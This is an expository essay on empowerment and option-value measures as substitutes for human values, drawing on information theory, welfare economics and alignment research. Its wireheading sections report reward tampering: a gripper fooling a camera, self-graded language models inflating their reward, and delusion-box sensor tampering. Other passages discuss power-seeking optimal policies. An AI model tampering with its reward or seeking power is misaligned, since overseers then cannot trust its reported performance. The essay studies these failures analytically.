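# Empowerment and option value as stand-ins for human values, and why they do not detect wireheading

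## What these signals measure and what wireheading means

A stand-in signal is a quantity that designers use in place of human values to train or judge an artificial agent. It can be computed without knowing what people value. The best-known example is empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, or the later state of the world. Other signals measure how many options a person has, or how complex and novel the world is. Researchers have proposed these signals for robots that have no set task and for assistants whose users' goals are unknown. Wireheading means raising a signal by interfering with its measurement, without achieving what the designers meant it to track. Because stand-in signals leave out what people value, they may also fail to distinguish an agent that tampers with the measurement from a useful one.

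### Why designers want a stand-in

Many artificial agents learn or plan by maximising a number, usually called reward or utility. Someone has to write the function that produces this number. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that designers had to build and adjust these functions case by case and translate every new task into the function's terms. This is a much bigger problem for an assistant meant to serve a person's interests in general than for an agent in a maze, because nobody has a complete list of those interests.

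Designers could instead infer what a person wants from what the person does, but different wants often lead to the same behaviour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that if a hundred possible goals produce only two observable behaviours, an observer learns at most one bit about the goal, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. They simulated 50,000 random one-step situations in which a perfectly rational person held one of five goals. Identifying the goal required 2.32 bits, but the outcome supplied only 0.50 on average. Most of the shortfall came from chance in the outcomes, and longer observation could reduce that part. The part that came from goals that produce the same behaviour would remain until the situation changed. Real people also make mistakes, so an observer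 has to guess which of their actions to count as evidence.

A stand-in signal avoids both problems. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure, illustrate the idea with an everyday example, a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't need to work through the possible courses of their lives to decide this. They seem to rely on a general preference for being prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to quantify that preference.

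### From entropy to empowerment

Entropy measures the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes three bits, and a certain outcome zero.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose X is the position of a wall switch and Y is the state of a lamp that always follows the switch. If someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, the mutual information is one bit. If nobody ever touches the switch, the mutual information is zero, even though the wiring works.

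Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

The working switch has a capacity of one bit whether or not anyone uses it. The capacity falls to zero if the cable is cut, and to about 0.53 bits if the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten.

Klyubin and colleagues applied this to an agent by treating its actions as the message and its own sensor as the receiver. In the n-step version the agent picks a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out and then reads its sensor. Write Aⁿ for the sequence that starts at time t and S for the sensor reading n steps later. Empowerment is

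E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S).

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable readings has one bit. Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. The maximisation is used only to score a position, not to describe what the agent will do there.

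Suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports its location. It could be in the middle of a large room, in a long corridor one cell wide, or at the corridor's closed end. Its empowerment depends on which of these places it is in and on the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead the measure covers.

| Steps ahead | Middle of the room | Middle of the corridor | Closed end of the corridor |
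|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 2 cells, 1.00 bit |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 11 cells, 3.46 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore heads for the middle of the room, which is often sensible. When Klyubin and colleagues scored the cells of a ten-by-ten maze over ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to everywhere else, although the agent had been given no information about distances. They also pointed out that empowerment can reflect danger. If death makes every action equally ineffective, empowerment falls to zero wherever a predator is sure to catch the agent within the horizon. However, danger beyond the horizon doesn't affect the score, and neither do the contents of the cells. If the corridor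 led to the only exit from a burning building, every figure in the table would stay the same as long as the fire was more than five steps away.

### Observations or states

The original definition counts effects on what the agent senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defend this choice in *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, with the example of turning a page. Turning it with the left hand or the right leaves the same page visible but feels different in the hands, so whether these are different acts depends on which sensations one considers. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the result has no usable control over it. They therefore define what an agent does by what it perceives, and leave aside how much influence it has from a "god's eye view".

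An experiment with a pushable box on the open grid shows the consequences. When the agent is near the box and has a sensor for the box's position, its five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because it can control the box's position as well as its own. Without the sensor, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

Later work often takes the state of the world as the target. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), a paper on faster computation for robots, uses the capacity from the agent's action to the next state, so the box would count whether or not the agent perceived it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It starts from the future state, then applies what it calls a sensor, a matrix that selects which components of the state matter. Somebody has to choose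 those components, which reintroduces a little judgement about what is important.

The choice of target matters a great deal for wireheading. Under the observation-based version, an agent can raise its score by moving to a place where its actions have clearer effects or by modifying its own sensors and actuators. Klyubin and colleagues list both, but their experiments deal only with modification. They had evolution in mind and did not treat modification as suspicious. A species in permanent darkness would lose its eyes, since eyes that register no effect of the animal's actions use resources without adding empowerment. If the animal could produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. A closed loop between an agent's output and its own input adds as many bits of empowerment as the same amount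 of control over anything else. State-based empowerment removes the direct reward for changing a sensor, at least when the sensor is not part of the state being measured, but a real system would still have to estimate that state from observations.

### Three families of signal

Empowerment in its original form is one of several signals that score the agent's own options. A simpler one is the number of legal moves open to an Othello player, which strong players try to keep high. Both are easy to compute when the rules of the world are known, and both favour an agent that avoids getting stuck.

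Another family of signals scores a person's options and has a machine increase them. Human empowerment, used as an assistant's objective, is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states. In the setting that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse, a robot and a human act at the same time, and the robot's behaviour is part of the environment the human acts in. A robot that unlocks a door raises the score because the human could then reach more places. To compute the score, the robot needs a model of the world and of the actions open to the human. The formula has no variable for the human's goal, so the robot does not need a model of what the human wants.

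Richness measures, several of which Salge and colleagues survey, look at how complex, novel or learnable the world or the agent's data is. Artificial curiosity rewards an agent for avoiding what is boring, either because it is fully predictable or because it is pure noise. Learning-progress measures reward an agent for improving its predictions, and the closely related compression progress rewards it for finding shorter ways to encode its data. Predictive information is the information that past states carry about future ones, and it is large only when a varied past helps to predict what follows. These measures mostly drive exploration, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment can stay in a place it has barely explored as long as its actions there have many distinct effects.

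All of these signals are weaker than an objective. An objective ranks outcomes, such as a win above a draw in chess. Empowerment ranks positions by how many outcomes can be reached from them, and gives no reason to pick one of those outcomes over another. Using an option can even lower the score, because opening a bottle of wine rules out every future in which it stays unopened. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants it to reach unless that state is itself highly empowered. Human empowerment has the same limit, because it counts everything a person could bring about, including things the person would hate. Richness has it too, since a war can be as complex and as novel as a festival. The 2005 slogan for empowerment was "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and that advice depends heavily on its opening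 condition.

Option value connects such counts to what people want. It is the value of keeping a choice open for someone who does not yet know what they will want. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow, and the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Ordering tea today is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth 10, so the option value of waiting is 5. Adding a third drink that the guest will certainly never want leaves the option value at 5, but raises the number of available outcomes from two to three and its logarithm from 1 bit to 1.58. Empowerment follows option value only to the extent that somebody might come to want the extra options.

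### Wireheading

The idea of wireheading comes from an experiment on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain works as a reward. The memoir of James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) describes how he found the effect. A rat with an implanted electrode was exploring an open field while receiving quarter-second trains of current from a hand-held button, and Olds noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last been stimulated. Later tests used an operant chamber, a box in which an animal can deliver the stimulus itself, for example by pressing a lever. Rats in such experiments stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards like food. A rat's reward system normally responds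 to things that help it survive, but the electrode produced the same response without them.

In the AI version, whatever computes an agent's reward takes the place of the brain's reward system. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describe wireheading as manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task. They contrast it with cases in which the reward function works as built but was badly designed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, formally define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true one. This definition covers badly designed rewards and does not require tampering. Usage varies, and Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, but they separate the two because the remedies differ.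 Designers can fix a badly written reward by writing a better one, but a better formula does not help if the agent controls the numbers that go into it. To prevent wireheading, they have to keep the agent from controlling the reward channel.

A forum post, *Defining AI wireheading*, starts from a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. Suppose a barometer supplies the reading. The AI does its job if it raises the pressure across the region, and it wireheads if it rewires the barometer. If it pressurises only the shed where the barometer stands, the barometer works correctly and the pressure around it really is high. This looks more like exploiting a careless specification than wireheading, although someone could reasonably call the shed part of the measuring apparatus. The boundary is also blurred in real systems. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned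 to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. They list this as reward hacking, although it worked entirely through what the camera could see.

### Failing to discourage and failing to reveal

A signal can fail in two ways when an agent can wirehead. It fails to discourage wireheading if an agent maximising it does at least as well by tampering as by honest work. It fails to reveal wireheading if someone who reads its value cannot tell whether the agent has tampered.

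Africa and Ting prove a result about the incentive to tamper with reward. Let reward lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on observations. Suppose that one action, available in every state, always makes the observed reward 1, while honest work yields at most r per step, with r below 1. Tampering now is then better than working now by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent weighs the future. This is because an agent that works for a step can do no better afterward than tamper from then on, and an agent that tampers at once can do the same. The result depends almost entirely on these assumptions. If tampering carried a penalty, were unreliable or were only sometimes available, it could lose to honest work.

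An experiment in the same paper shows both failures. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on tasks that included one-sentence news summaries, which they scored by overlap with a reference summary. When the model's grade for its own work served as its reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its actual score was near 0.05. Under an external reward, reward and score were both around 0.20. Without the outside score, the self-graded Llama might have looked like an excellent summariser. A good part of the inflation came from overconfidence rather than incentive, since self-grades on summaries exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 when they determined reward and still by about 0.55 when the reward ignored them.

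The two failures do not always occur together. If tampering takes long enough to arrange, an agent may have no incentive to attempt it, yet the signal would still look normal if someone else interfered with the sensor. Conversely, an agent may gain a great deal by rewiring its barometer but be detectable because the reading is higher than any natural pressure. The hardest case to detect is what *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, another forum post, calls reward function input tampering, in which the agent gives the reward function the same inputs that a truly desirable world would have produced. Any quantity computed from those inputs alone is then the same in both cases. Observation-based empowerment is vulnerable to a version of this. In a 2005 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, which capped its empowerment at 4 bits. Once they let the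 agent jump far enough, it reached the cap from all six starting places they tried. An agent that stayed where it was but could write any of the 16 readings directly into the sensor, through what later authors call a delusion box, would also have scored 4 bits.

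## The mathematics of why a measure of options cannot tell goals apart

An agent with a delusion box can score as high as one that really moves around the grid because the formula for empowerment contains nothing about what the outcomes are. It contains only probabilities. Written out in full, mutual information is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of an action x and an outcome y, and p(x,y) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose someone relabels the outcomes one to one, so that each old outcome gets a new name and no two share a name. Every term in the sum keeps its value and at most changes its place, so the total stays the same. Relabelling the actions makes no difference either. Since this holds for every pattern of use, the largest total, which is the channel capacity, stays the same too.

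Relabelling in this sense includes rewiring a machine so that its buttons produce the same outcomes in a different order. It also includes replacing every outcome with a worse one, as long as the new outcomes are as easy to tell apart as the old ones. Neither change affects mutual information. Treating two outcomes as one, by contrast, can lower mutual information but never raise it. A designer can therefore choose which differences between outcomes count, but cannot use the formula to express that one outcome is better than another.

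### Four buttons

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. If someone presses all four equally often, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be beforehand, at log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing which button they pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the capacity is 2 bits. There are 24 ways to wire the four buttons to the four outcomes, and all of them give 2 bits. The capacity would still be 2 bits if the outcomes were four pitches of the same unpleasant hum.

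Now suppose one outcome is worth 10 to the person at the panel and the other three are worth 0. A person who knows the wiring presses the right button and gets 10. If an electrician has shuffled the wires without telling anyone, the person has to guess, and the first press is worth (10 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2.5 on average.

| Panel | Channel capacity | Average payoff of the first press |
|---|---|---|
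| Payoffs 10, 0, 0, 0, and the person knows the wiring | 2 bits | 10 |
| Payoffs 10, 0, 0, 0, with a fixed shuffle the person doesn't know | 2 bits | 2.5 |
| Four different outcomes, all worth 0 | 2 bits | 0 |
| All four buttons produce the outcome worth 10 | 0 bits | 10 |

An assistant that maximised the person's channel capacity would rank the top three panels equally and the last panel below them.

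A fixed shuffle is often a small problem, because the person can try the buttons in turn. Finding the good one takes 2.5 presses on average, so the person collects an average of 85 over ten presses instead of 100. The shuffle becomes a serious problem if the person gets only one press, or if one of the other outcomes is an injury.

The shuffled panel's score of 2 bits also depends on whose knowledge is used in the calculation. An assistant that can see the wiring computes 2 bits. A person who considers all 24 wirings equally likely expects every button to produce each outcome with a chance of one in four, so the capacity computed from those beliefs is zero. Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, gives a larger example in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Anyone with an internet connection could, in principle, send a fairly short string of bits that would give them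 control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation of capacity would include that control, because sending the string is one of their possible actions, but nobody can feasibly work out what the string is. The gap is even wider in a thought experiment about a box that enciphers a person's every action. Cannell suggests counting only the states an agent could realistically reach, and modelling its future actions as the product of limited computation. This would lower the score of the shuffled panel, provided the assistant had a good model of what the person knows, but not the score of the panel with four worthless outcomes.

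Measuring the actions people actually take does not avoid the problem. This measure, effective empowerment, is the information those actions carry about later states. A person who knows the wiring and wants the 10 gets it every time by pressing the same button. The outcome never varies, so these actions carry 0 bits, the lowest possible score. Someone who presses at random on the same panel scores the full 2 bits but averages only 2.5.

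### What noise and longer horizons change

Noise lowers capacity, and it usually makes a device less useful too, so one might hope that the two fall together. Consider again the switch whose lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten. Because both settings fail equally often, the best pattern of use is to set the switch by tossing a fair coin, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Someone who then looks at the switch is still uncertain about the lamp by

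H(Y|X) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits,

so the capacity is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. The failures remove almost half of the score. If the right state of the lamp is worth 10 and the wrong state nothing, they reduce the average payoff only from 10 to 9.

Suppose instead that the switch does the opposite of its label nine times in ten. This is the earlier switch with its labels reversed, so the two probabilities in the formula swap and the capacity is still 0.53 bits. A person who trusts the labels now gets 1 on average, but gets 9 on average after noticing the reversal and using the switch the other way round. Capacity is lowest when the switch fails exactly half the time, because nobody could learn to use such a switch.

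Noise can also give the less valuable of two devices the higher capacity. The four buttons with payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 0 provide an example. In one faulty panel, the good button works perfectly and the other three each produce one of the three worthless outcomes at random. Only two kinds of press have distinguishable effects, so the capacity is 1 bit, and the person can still get 10 every time. In another panel, the good button and one of its neighbours each produce the good outcome half the time and a worthless one otherwise, while the remaining two buttons work. Three kinds of press are distinguishable, so the capacity rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but the person can get at most 5 on average, half as much as with the first panel.

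Invariance under relabelling applies only to a single calculation of capacity, but an agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go compares the capacities of different positions. If one of the four outcomes is fatal, the person has 2 bits before pressing anything, and the fatal button contributes as much to that figure as the others do. After the fatal outcome the person's capacity is zero, while after any of the others it may still be 2 bits. An assistant that compares these later capacities would therefore steer the person away from the fatal button. Empowerment can distinguish outcomes that leave people with different numbers of options, but it can't distinguish a compliment from an insult if both leave the same number of things to do next.

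### Counting options in economics

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They wanted to rank menus, which they also call opportunity sets, by how much freedom each one offers the person choosing from it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one possible ranking, by the number of options on the menu. The axioms are these:

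- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the indifference axiom, a menu of tea alone ties with a menu of juice alone. By independence, adding coffee to both preserves the tie, so tea and coffee tie with juice and coffee. Coffee alone also ties with milk alone, so adding juice to both shows that juice and coffee tie with juice and milk. Tea and coffee therefore tie with juice and milk, although the two menus share no drinks. Swapping one drink at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie. By monotonicity, tea and coffee beat tea alone, and by independence they still do when the same new drinks are added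 to both menus. A longer menu therefore always beats a shorter one.

Empowerment gives the same ranking in a deterministic world, because there it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can reach. The axioms show more clearly why the quality of the options doesn't affect the ranking. Under the indifference axiom, a person whose only possible job is one they love has the same freedom as a person whose only possible job is one they hate, and the independence axiom extends this indifference to menus of every size.

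The economist Amartya Sen objected that a set of bad options can't be worth as much as an equally large set of good ones. In his view, nobody can judge how much freedom a menu gives a person without asking what that person values. Pattanaik and Xu didn't present counting as a satisfying answer either, and called it a "naive principle". A defender of the axioms can reply that they concern freedom of choice and not welfare. A menu with one option offers no choice, so any two such menus give equal freedom of choice, however good or bad the options are. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to measure freedom alone. It doesn't help a designer who wants to use the count in place of human values, because that designer needs to know how good the options are, which the axioms leave out.

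A different objection to the independence axiom is that it ignores how similar the options are. A train alone ties with a blue bus alone, so under the axiom they must still tie when a red bus is added to each. Most travellers would say that the train and the red bus give them more choice than two buses that differ only in colour. Empowerment has the same problem whenever the measured state of the world includes the colour of the bus.

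Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of this literature, traces the result to the information used. If nothing is known about preferences, a measure of freedom can reflect only quantity. One cautious approach ranks a menu above another only if it contains everything on the other and more, but this leaves most pairs of menus unranked. Counting options ranks every pair, but with what Foster calls "profound arbitrariness". If the person has a single known preference, economists traditionally value a menu by its best option alone, so the button panel would be worth 10 whether it had one working button or four.

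Valuing a menu by its best option has its own critics. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Under this approach, her menu has the same value in a society where engineering is the only job open to her as in one where she chooses it from many attractive careers. Many people would think she is freer in the second society, and this intuition is the main reason to give unchosen options any weight.

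A person might also turn out to have any of several preferences, which is a case between total ignorance and a single known preference. One menu then offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other's. As the set of possible preferences grows from one to all, this test changes from comparing best options to checking whether one menu contains the other. Foster also describes an extension by Kenneth Arrow that assigns a probability to each possible preference and averages the value of the best option. When every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

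The button panel shows why. Suppose one of the four outcomes will turn out to be worth 10 and the others nothing, with equal chances for each. A panel that offers one outcome then has an expected value of 2.5, and each further outcome adds another 2.5, so counting outcomes ranks the panels correctly. Counting fails if the fourth outcome is like the drink that the guest would never want, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being the valuable one. A panel with outcomes one and two is then worth about 6.7 and a panel with outcomes three and four about 3.3, although both offer two outcomes and 1 bit.

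Counting options is therefore a sensible policy for someone who has no idea what people want. Designers of AI systems may be unable to write a complete list of human values, but they do know, for example, that people would rather keep their fingers than lose them, and a bare count of options leaves that knowledge out.

### Using a signal to find a concept

A stand-in signal that makes a poor objective might still help an AI system acquire a better one. A system that has learned a detailed model of the world probably has some internal representation of people and their goals. Designers could try to base the system's objective on whatever that representation stands for. But the representation develops during learning, so nobody can say in advance which part of the network will contain it.

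Cannell thinks evolution faced the same problem with brains and solved it by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains the idea in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). The older parts of the brain, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate circuits that respond to crude versions of important concepts. The newer parts learn much better versions from experience. A crude circuit and its learned counterpart tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation lets the innate circuit locate the learned concept and connect to it. The animal's drives can then respond to the learned concept. Cannell's example is sexual attraction, which he thinks may start from simple detectors for human shapes and symmetry.

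These innate detectors can be very crude. Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem has a built-in face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A comparable circuit in mice, which helps them notice approaching birds, responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper part of the visual field.

For an AI system, designers would supply the crude detector themselves. It might respond to signs that someone is gaining or losing control over their life. Training would search the learned model for the part whose activity best matches the detector's and connect that part to the system's motivation. Byrnes reports that this is Cannell's main proposal for building an AI that tries to empower humanity. Its advantage over maximising channel capacity directly is that a concept of helping people, learned from many examples, could include much of what people care about, none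 of which is in the channel capacity formula.

But a correlation can also pick out the wrong concept. Suppose 50 of 100 scenes contain a face, and a blob detector responds to 45 of those and to 5 of the others. The learned concept of a face agrees with the detector in 90 scenes. If the system has also learned the concept of three dark blobs in a triangle, which agrees in all 100, a search for the best match would select that instead. The method works only if the system has learned the intended concept and no concept that also matches the detector's mistakes, or if something other than the correlation favours the intended concept.

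Situations that never come up in training cause a further problem. Suppose there are ten kinds of situation and training covers seven. Any yes-or-no concept that agrees with the detector in those seven matches it perfectly in training. There are 2³ = 8 such concepts, because each of the other three situations can be a yes or a no. The correlation gives no reason to prefer one of the eight. Similarly, relabelling the panel produced 24 different wirings with the same score.

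Byrnes raises the problem with a human example in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Suppose a person finds it unpleasant to learn that someone else is helpless. They can relieve the feeling by helping, by avoiding thoughts of the other person, or by coming to see that person as less than human and so as not mattering. All three remove the unpleasant signal, and Byrnes doesn't see how a designer could make a system reliably learn to help. Avoiding thoughts of the person is close to wireheading, since it stops the signal without changing the situation that caused it. Byrnes says he will stay very concerned about the plan until someone shows him the exact proxy designers would use.

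In his own post, Byrnes puts the objection more generally. Designers will choose a proxy, a training procedure and an environment, and the resulting system will pursue some goal Y. He expects Y to differ from empowerment because he thinks a perfect transfer of the intended goal is unrealistic. He argues that designers should therefore ask whether they want Y itself, rather than asking separately whether empowerment would be a good goal and how close Y comes to it. Byrnes considers the method on the right track and describes Cannell's proposals as very similar to his own. He disagrees largely about difficulty. He suspects that human social instincts consist of something like 30 separate innate reactions, where Cannell might expect about five, and that finding them will take a big research project.

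Cannell replies to the comment that his article doesn't depend on proxy matching, which he calls his "current best vague guess" about how the brain solves the problem. He says the empowerment of others is conceptually the system's core utility function, not something it learns, although in practice the system would probably also need a drive for its own empowerment to get started. He adds that a purely selfish AI would face the same difficulty, since it would have to find itself in its learned model before it could compute its own empowerment. This is a fair point about engineering, but it gives limited comfort about safety, because a system that locates people badly could be very effective at serving the wrong thing, while a selfish system that locates itself badly is likely to be ineffective. Building the empowerment formula directly into the system also brings back the invariance under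 relabelling that a learned concept might have avoided.

Byrnes also doubts that a system would have a dependable concept of empowerment to find. He understands the word perfectly well, but he doesn't know how someone could spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. A system that learned the concept from everyday examples of people helping people might have just as little idea how to apply it in an unfamiliar future. He suggests that researchers who want to use empowerment should work out a robust formula themselves and give the system many worked examples of it.

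Designers would have some ways to check which goals a system had learned. Cannell proposes using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find its models of other agents and reuse those circuits as proxies in the next system. He also wants to test systems in sealed simulated worlds whose inhabitants have no concept of computers. Byrnes supports both ideas but warns that the same training procedure could produce a well-behaved system in the simulation and a badly behaved one outside it, because the two worlds differ. Cannell answers that people born in the year 0 and in 2000 grew up in very different worlds without much effect on their basic concern for others, and that any usable method should be at least as robust. This comparison assumes that the system's motives are already as well grounded as human motives, which Byrnes doubts.

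## Arguments and theorems on when more options serve what people want

Having more options could help most people most of the time, even though a count of options ignores how good they are. Economists and computer scientists have proved results that support this, and Cannell argues that more options help with nearly every long-term goal. Each argument considers a range of possible goals instead of one known goal, so its strength depends on how well that range matches what people want.

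### Preferring a larger menu

Suppose a woman chooses a restaurant today and will order tonight. One restaurant serves only salad, one serves only steak, and one serves both. If she already knew that she would want steak, the restaurant with both dishes would be worth exactly as much to her as the steakhouse. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who may strictly prefer the longer menu to either of the short ones. He assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. He proved that anyone who ranks menus in this way acts as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Formally, they rank each menu A by

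V(A) = Σ max over x in A of u(x, s),

where the sum runs over the possible tastes s, and u(x, s) is the worth of dish x under taste s, weighted by how likely that taste is.

Like Arrow's method, this formula averages the value of the best option, so a dish adds value only if some possible taste makes it the best on the menu. Kreps's theorem therefore supports option value, but it supports counting options only when each could turn out to be the person's favourite.

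The theorem also starts from the woman's own ranking of menus, which an assistant would have to learn. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that in standard versions of the model, even a complete ranking can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. For example, a 50 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 25 percent chance of gaining 20 both add 5 to the value of a menu. People can also misjudge what they will want later. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use the salad and steak example and work out when a person correctly anticipates her later choices and when she completely overlooks tastes she will have. An assistant therefore has good reason to keep more options open than a person asks for, since she won't request an option whose use she doesn't foresee.

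### Power as an average over goals

An assistant that doesn't know a person's ranking of menus could instead average over possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in this way. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives a number to every state of the world, and they draw R from a probability distribution. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state s onward, when a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ as much as one now and γ lies between 0 and 1. Power is then

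POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

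| States the agent can choose and stay in | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit of empowerment, however many the agent already has, but the gain in power shrinks from 0.17 to 0.05. Measured by power, extra options matter most to an agent that has very few.

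Unlike channel capacity, power is calculated using a distribution over goals, which can represent what people want. If the distribution contained only goals that favour a dead end, the dead end would have the highest power. But with independent random rewards, relabelling the states does not affect power, so a panel with four good outcomes has the same power as a panel with four bad ones. The same is true of empowerment.

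Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, seeking power is optimal for most goals. Suppose that turning left puts an agent in room A permanently, while turning right leads to a junction where it can enter either room B or room C permanently. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways, and four of these put the best room on the right. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward should therefore turn right for four of the six goals. In the theorem, "most goals" means most of the versions of a goal that attach the same rewards to different states, with each version given equal weight.

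The theorem requires the choices on the right to include a copy of the choices on the left, after relabeling the states. If neither side contains a copy of the other, the theorem does not apply. It also assumes an agent that plans perfectly, and Turner and colleagues leave agents that learn to future work. The horizon also matters, because an agent that cares only about the next step compares room A with the junction, and with independent random rewards each is equally likely to be better.

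Turner and colleagues were investigating the danger that AI systems might gain power over people. Their theorem is a weaker argument for helping people by giving them options, because a person's goals are not a random rearrangement of rewards. For example, if a person is bleeding, room A is a hospital, and rooms B and C are broom cupboards, the person doesn't have the goals that favour turning right.

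### A lower bound on average reward

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a result about assistants themselves, which they also tested in simulations. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. Let E be this quantity added up over time, with later steps counting for less. Let J be the reward the person obtains, averaged over many possible goals and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 3.1 is

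√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J² ≥ (e/β)² E,

where e is about 2.72 and β describes how reliably the person picks good actions. A person with a β near 0 acts almost at random, and one with a high β acts almost perfectly. If E is 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the average reward is at least 0.43 for a β of 2, but the guarantee falls to 0.09 for a β of 10. The same amount of empowerment therefore guarantees less for a more capable person.

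The proof has two steps. First, a person's situation far enough in the future is related to an action taken today only through their goal, which influences the action and keeps shaping what they do. The action therefore carries no more information about the distant future than about the goal. Second, a person who acts at random reveals nothing about their goal, and a person who acts noisily can reveal much only if good actions bring noticeably more reward than random ones, so high effective empowerment implies a sizeable reward.

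This argument depends on four assumptions, one of which is that goals are spread evenly over states, so that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Under this assumption, people are as likely to want a state in which they have lost a finger as one in which they have kept it. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but only with a correction that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. To compute the correction, a designer would need some of the knowledge of human values that the signal was meant to replace.

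Every state must also be reachable. As written, the condition mentions only the starting state, but the proof requires the distant future to be independent of where the person is now. Irreversible outcomes such as death and permanent injury break this independence. Suppose someone chooses almost at random between two doors that lock behind them. The choice determines where they will be from then on, so it gives about one bit of information about the distant future, but it reveals almost nothing about what they want. Their β is close to 0, so the formula wrongly implies that E is too.

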